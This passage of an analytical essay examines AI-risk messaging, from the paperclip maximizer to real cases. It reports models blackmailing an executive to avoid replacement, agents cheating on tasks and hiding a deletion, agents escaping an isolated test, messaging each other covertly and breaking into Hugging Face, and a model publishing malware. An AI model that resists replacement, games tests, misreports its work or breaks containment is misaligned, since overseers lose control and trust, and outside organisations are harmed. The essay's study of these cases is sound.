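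This is good evidence that a campaign with room for one message should not choose extinction. It is weaker evidence that talk of extinction has no effect, because the method only ranks messages against each other, and the message that comes last may still increase concern. The slogans tested were also too short to explain why an AI would harm anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of such a danger. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

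The researchers discuss an exception to the explanation from personal experience. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, mobilized people although it was fiction about an enormous disaster. They reply that viewers had learned about Hiroshima at school, and that many could remember bombed cities. If they are right, an invented catastrophe works better when audiences can connect it with something that has happened. People who hear about the paperclip maximizer have no such memory to draw on.

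In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of the threat to them as a political matter. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore be rated the most compelling and still lead more people to retrain than to take political action.

In other studies, warnings about catastrophe seem to increase support for regulation very easily. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes with educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

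The AI Impacts result was very different, with only 20% of participants raising their estimates. The two studies used different materials, but they also measured persuasion differently. Wilson asked people how far their views had moved, and someone who has just read about a catastrophe may feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer. AI Impacts asked for a numerical estimate before and after, and most people gave the same number twice. A study that only asks people whether a story persuaded them is therefore weak evidence that it did.

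Some critics have the opposite worry, that stories about extinction are so effective that they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. The campaign over missing children gives this some support, since abductions by strangers got more attention than runaways, which were much more common. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. A summary by DIZH, a digitalization programme of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants stayed highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings.

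In announcing the results, Hoes wrote that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but calls that phrase obnoxious. The phrase makes it unlikely that Hoes was trying to defend the people who tell such stories. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

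The experiments rebut the critics' claim for individual readers but don't settle whether it holds for newspapers and parliaments. Readers can worry about two things at once, but newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time. The New York Times's coverage of Elizabeth Smart, for example, left less room for other missing children. Testing the claim in full would require tracking articles, hearings and budgets as well as opinions.

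### Do people understand the argument?

The studies provide the least evidence about understanding, which the stories are mainly supposed to improve. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Hou and colleagues tested their readers and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions correctly, but the questions were about facts in the articles, such as what Claude had threatened to reveal. A reader could answer that correctly without understanding why an AI with an ordinary goal might have a reason to blackmail someone.

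Of the 111 experts in Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this.) Yet 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. Many experts had therefore met the idea, or worked it out, without knowing the term for it. They could have got it from the paperclip story, though the survey included no question about this.

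The experts who knew the terms were also more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

That may be true, but the survey can't show it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and about one in eleven participants were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. The relationship was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested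 in safety may have been more likely to do so.

Field also asked what the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was. One expert named the idea that AIs will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another said people wrongly expect a rogue AI when they should fear slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. A third named the belief that we can turn AIs off. None of the answers Field published mentions paperclips, Midas or a broom. The experts who complained about fiction had robot films in mind, which is some evidence against the view that the paperclip story is what gives the subject a bad name among specialists.

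Anyone running a direct test would also have to decide which parts of the argument matter most. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points on which informed people disagree. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, where many leading AI researchers and critics have appeared. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

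The researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs in which both came from the same person. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts or what is valuable. Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so listeners often had to supply the steps on which the dispute depended.

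Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today, but they differ on how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new threat, so that a personal AI assistant would block a manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine and argues that a single failure could be final.

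The paperclip story starts with an unrivalled superintelligence, so it presupposes Yampolskiy's position on both speed and recovery without giving a reason for it. If Koçak and colleagues are right about where the disagreement lies, a researcher testing whether the story helps people follow the debate should ask them about speed and recovery as well as the machine's goal. Readers of the story might do well on the questions about the goal but no better than people who haven't read it on the other two.

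## Are observed cases of AI misbehaviour replacing the invented ones?

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky first wrote about paperclips, they had few real cases of misbehaving AI. Advocates now have many, including systems that cheated at games, blackmailed an imaginary executive and broke into the computers of real companies. They increasingly use these cases instead of the stories, though the systems involved behave less like a paperclip maximizer than one might expect.

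### The boat that never finished

The first widely told case came from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment with CoastRunners, in which players race motorboats. Researchers trained a program by reinforcement learning, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each turn to hit them. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

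Researchers call this *specification gaming*, meaning that a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a public list of such cases in 2018. In one, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one turned the red block over instead, because the reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. Google DeepMind (2020), an article on specification gaming, introduced the idea with the myth of King Midas and also retold the boat race. At that stage the real cases supported the old story rather than replacing it.

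The boat is a good substitute for Midas. It shows a capable system scoring well on its own measure without doing what people wanted, and the clip is short and funny enough to share. But anyone who watches it can see the fault at once, just as Garfinkel expected people to notice if a house-cleaning robot ripped open cushions. The program had no representation of being in a race or of people being able to switch it off, so the case is not evidence that a machine would resist correction.

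The boat also illustrates only outer misalignment, since the researchers rewarded the wrong thing. In a later experiment with a game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but the program had learned a different goal. This failure is close to what Yudkowsky says he meant by the paperclips, but few people outside the field have heard of the experiment.

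### Blackmail in an invented company

A more dramatic example appeared in 2025, when Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the main test, the model plays "Alex", an assistant that reads the company's email and has instructions to promote American interests. The emails show that the company is changing direction and that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has the opposite goals. They also show that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried it in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 tried it in 80 and Qwen3 in 9, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

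Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. With only the threat, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86 runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped entirely. In another scenario, the model faced no threat, but its instructions conflicted with the company's plans, and a rival firm asked it for secret blueprints. Every model leaked them at least occasionally. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

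These comparisons are the most informative part of the study because they show that the models were reacting to the threat or the conflict rather than blackmailing people at random. They only partly fit the idea that an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to protect itself, since some models tried to avoid replacement even when they had no assigned goal to protect. Anthropic could not tell whether this came from a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

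The high rates are weak evidence of how often AI systems would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make their own models misbehave, and removed the honest alternatives. For instance, Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive could not be reached. Anthropic acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown close together may have prompted the models to connect them, as a reader expects a gun in the first act of a play to be fired later.

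Anthropic also chose the example for its effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Campaigners for missing children chose Adam Walsh's case for much the same reason, although Anthropic, unlike them, arranged the event itself.

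*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025), criticizes research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Those earlier researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and the paper urges AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes. It is especially easy to read human traits into an AI's blackmail message, because it reads just like something a desperate employee would write.

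Anthropic's comparisons of runs with and without a threat answer part of this criticism, since they are more than an anecdote. Anthropic also has a reply to the charge that the scenario was artificial. In another experiment, it told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it said it was a test. Anthropic suggests that more realistic tests might therefore find more misbehaviour.

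That is possible, but nobody randomly assigned the runs to the two groups, so the difference might not come from what the model believed. A model already inclined to act on the emails may also be more inclined to treat them as real. The result does rule out the explanation that the models blackmailed Kyle only because they recognized the scenario as fiction.

Stories about dangerous machines may also have helped to produce this behaviour, the best-known evidence that machines are dangerous. Anthropic's researchers returned to the case in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

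This explanation weakens the link with the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's machine protects itself because it has reasoned that doing so leads to more paperclips, whereas a model that imitates a fictional villain may not have reasoned at all. The Next Web (2026) points out that the victim would suffer either way. But the cause affects the remedy, and Anthropic's remedy was to write new stories in which AI characters in similar situations refuse to do harm and explain why. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test.

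A real example, unlike an invented one, can go out of date, and a critic can now say that the developers have fixed the blackmail problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes newer failures, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. None of these is as easy to retell as the story of a model blackmailing an executive over his affair.

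### How often do agents cheat?

Other researchers now count ordinary cases rather than look for one striking case. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. The tracker's measure of *reward hacking*, which is close to specification gaming, is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

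Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the other end of the range, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the cheats he describes, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

This case is undramatic, but it illustrates the argument on a small scale. The agent achieved the stated goal, more free space, by sacrificing something the request didn't mention. Unlike the paperclip example, this one comes with a rate, though the rate depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them.

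AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking ability, but that how often they tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability. These rates also contradict the impression the paperclip story can give that a machine becomes more dangerous simply by becoming more intelligent. AISI concludes that the details of training make a large difference, but adds that capable models could still do more damage each time they cheat, or hide it better. The models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them about it is not a reliable safeguard.

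Agents also pick up cheating from one another, which the three stories give no reason to expect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents had no earlier work to see, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of the agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing.

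### Agents that left the test

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into a real company while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it happened. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including an unreleased one, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. But they could all reach a service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and connect to the internet.

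Some then went looking for solutions to their tasks. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand the significance. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

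The agents were mostly struggling with tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already found the answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution because they had read online that the grading program would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the extra effort did not improve their scores.

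The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models attacked real organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, realized the system was real and stopped.

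Claude Mythos 5 went further and published malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that judgment after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model continued until the evidence was unmistakable. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Reruns also suggested that the internal model may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking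 when restarted from the same point.

Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. The same caution applies to the blackmail experiment, where the evidence that realism mattered came from the model's own statements. The accepted meaning of these incidents changed within a couple of months because investigators could go back to the records, whereas people took years to start arguing about what the paperclip story meant.

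### How the cases compare with the stories

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face includes the clip of the boat going round in circles as an early example of the same problem.

| Case | What it shares with the stories | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | It pursued a score against the designers' intention | It made no plan to avoid correction, and the fault was obvious |
| Blackmail tests | A harmless goal led to a harmful way of avoiding replacement | Researchers built the situation, and the models may have imitated fiction |
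| Hugging Face | Agents gathered access and passwords in order to pass a test | There were many agents with mixed motives, and some refused to take part |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It kept pursuing a narrow task despite the harm | It never pursued a goal beyond the exercise |

The Hugging Face incident is surprisingly similar to Soares's version of the broom, which keeps adding water because it can't be certain that the cauldron is full. The agents had the answer but kept going because they were not confident that the grader would accept it. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence, observed in agents that were not superintelligent.

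Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want but doesn't care, also has a real counterpart. One agent recognized that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized and could be risky, but still returned to the goal of finding a solution.

But a paperclip maximizer would never have behaved like this group. Bostrom's machine acts alone, with a fixed goal and no scruples, whereas these agents picked up goals from each other. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO", as though that were permission. Others got in each other's way. A few called the project unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

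The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their setup. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If a machine's behaviour came entirely from one overriding goal, we would not expect a change of setup to matter so much, unless the machine was hiding its goal.

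*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper named after the old example, tests more systematically whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks on subjects such as evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this test to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The developers first trained it on examples of good answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, where rewards depended on checks a program could make, such as whether the answer to a maths problem was right. If rewarding success encourages a model to seek power, the last stage should make instrumental reasoning more common.

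The model showed such reasoning on 19 of the 76 tasks after the first stage and on 35 early in reinforcement learning, but on only 9 by the end of training. A larger model in the same family also ended lower than it started, at 22% compared with 36%.

This is limited evidence against the simple view that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. Another AI model judged the answers, and at the peak a second judge agreed with it only 55% of the time. The test also measures what a model writes about a situation, and a model can write about evading shutdown without trying to do it.

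OpenAI saw the opposite trend in one of the training runs behind its unreleased model, where attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. The difference may be that a model that only answers maths problems has little to gain from extra access, while an agent with tools and a badly protected test can get a higher score by breaking in. If that is right, instrumental behaviour depends on the opportunities in training as well as on the goal. The paperclip story leaves out training, so readers can't learn this from it.

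### Are the new cases more typical?

Best compared the missing-children campaign's examples with a count of actual cases. Nobody could do this for the paperclip maximizer, but Anthropic has attempted something similar for its incidents. It searched about 481 million records of Claude's activity for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

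An AI agent that breaks into a real company is very unusual, at least in the records Anthropic searched, while milder cheating is common. The break-ins also happened under special conditions: the models had instructions to hack something, and the AI companies had turned off safeguards that protect the public versions. Thinking of a typical AI agent as one that breaks into companies is roughly the same mistake as thinking of a typical missing child as a kidnapping victim.

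The comparison is imperfect because mild and severe AI cases may have the same cause, whereas a murder by a stranger doesn't help explain why teenagers run away. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some complex cheating, and it thinks this may have made its model more likely to use similar methods in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Cawley (2026) makes the general claim in the headline of an article about Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If the claim is true, using a severe incident as an example exaggerates the usual harm but shows the mechanism correctly.

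The evidence from observed cases is incomplete. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Yet a slightly later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of cheating on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the two tests may measure different tendencies, in which case a good record on ordinary tasks would be less reassuring than it looks.

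The new cases are more representative of how AI systems fail today than the stories are. They involve training, badly designed tests and careless supervision, and they suggest practical work, such as isolating computers properly or rewarding an agent for admitting that a task is impossible. But most people who tell the paperclip story are warning about human extinction, which none of the new cases involved. Someone who cites a stolen password as evidence of that danger still has to argue that later systems will be far more capable and that people won't have corrected the fault by then.

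### What advocates tell people now

Some advocates no longer use a central story. *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, presents MIRI's case as a series of numbered claims, supported by real comparisons. To show that AI progress need not stop at human level, it cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no knowledge of the board game Go and was better than any human player after three days. This example is harder to ridicule than a paperclip factory, but it is about ability and doesn't help a reader imagine what a machine with the wrong goals would do.

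Yudkowsky and Soares went back to fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which opens its chapters with short parables. In one, birdlike aliens care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests and find it hard to believe that another intelligent species might not. The parable makes the same point as the paperclip maximizer, but here the readers are the ones who don't care about the stones, so they can see that such indifference requires neither stupidity nor malice. The parable also leaves out the factory owner, whose order misled many people about the paperclip example.

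The book also tells a longer story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and eventually causes human extinction. The authors present the story as one of many ways things could go and don't claim that it will happen.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub. In 2025 he likened humanity to someone who has a very cute cub and should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The comparison is quick to explain and, unlike the stories of Midas and the broom, conveys that a system could be harmless and even charming now but become dangerous as it gains strength. It also presents AI as something people raise, which is closer to training than a wish or a spell is.

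The weakness of comparing AI to a tiger is that people already know what tigers are like. Tigers come from a long line of predators, so people who hear the comparison may conclude that AI is dangerous because it has a savage nature. Bostrom chose paperclips partly to avoid that idea. A critic can also reply that people bred wolves into friendly dogs.

None of this has solved Jacob Coxon's problem of how to convey specific scenarios in which AI ends humanity. The Associated Press report that quoted him, carried by ABC News, shows why. Its nuclear scenario is specific enough for experts to check, and the RAND researchers it cites concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards on the systems that control them. Its engineered-disease scenario is also specific, but in RAND's version people plan and carry out the attack.

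A detailed scenario gives listeners something to picture, but they may doubt any of its details, such as the dates in "AI 2027". Advocates can reply that a superintelligence would probably choose a method nobody had thought of, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't help listeners picture how the AI would win.

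A vague warning such as "We could lose control of AI" avoids these objections and is hard to disprove, but a general audience will find it just as hard to imagine and won't learn from it what to look out for. The Hugging Face incident now comes closest to solving this problem for advocates because it is both detailed and true. They can describe agents that left their test, shared what they had learned and broke into another company's computers. But the incident doesn't show how AI could kill everyone, so advocates still need a scenario to explain that.
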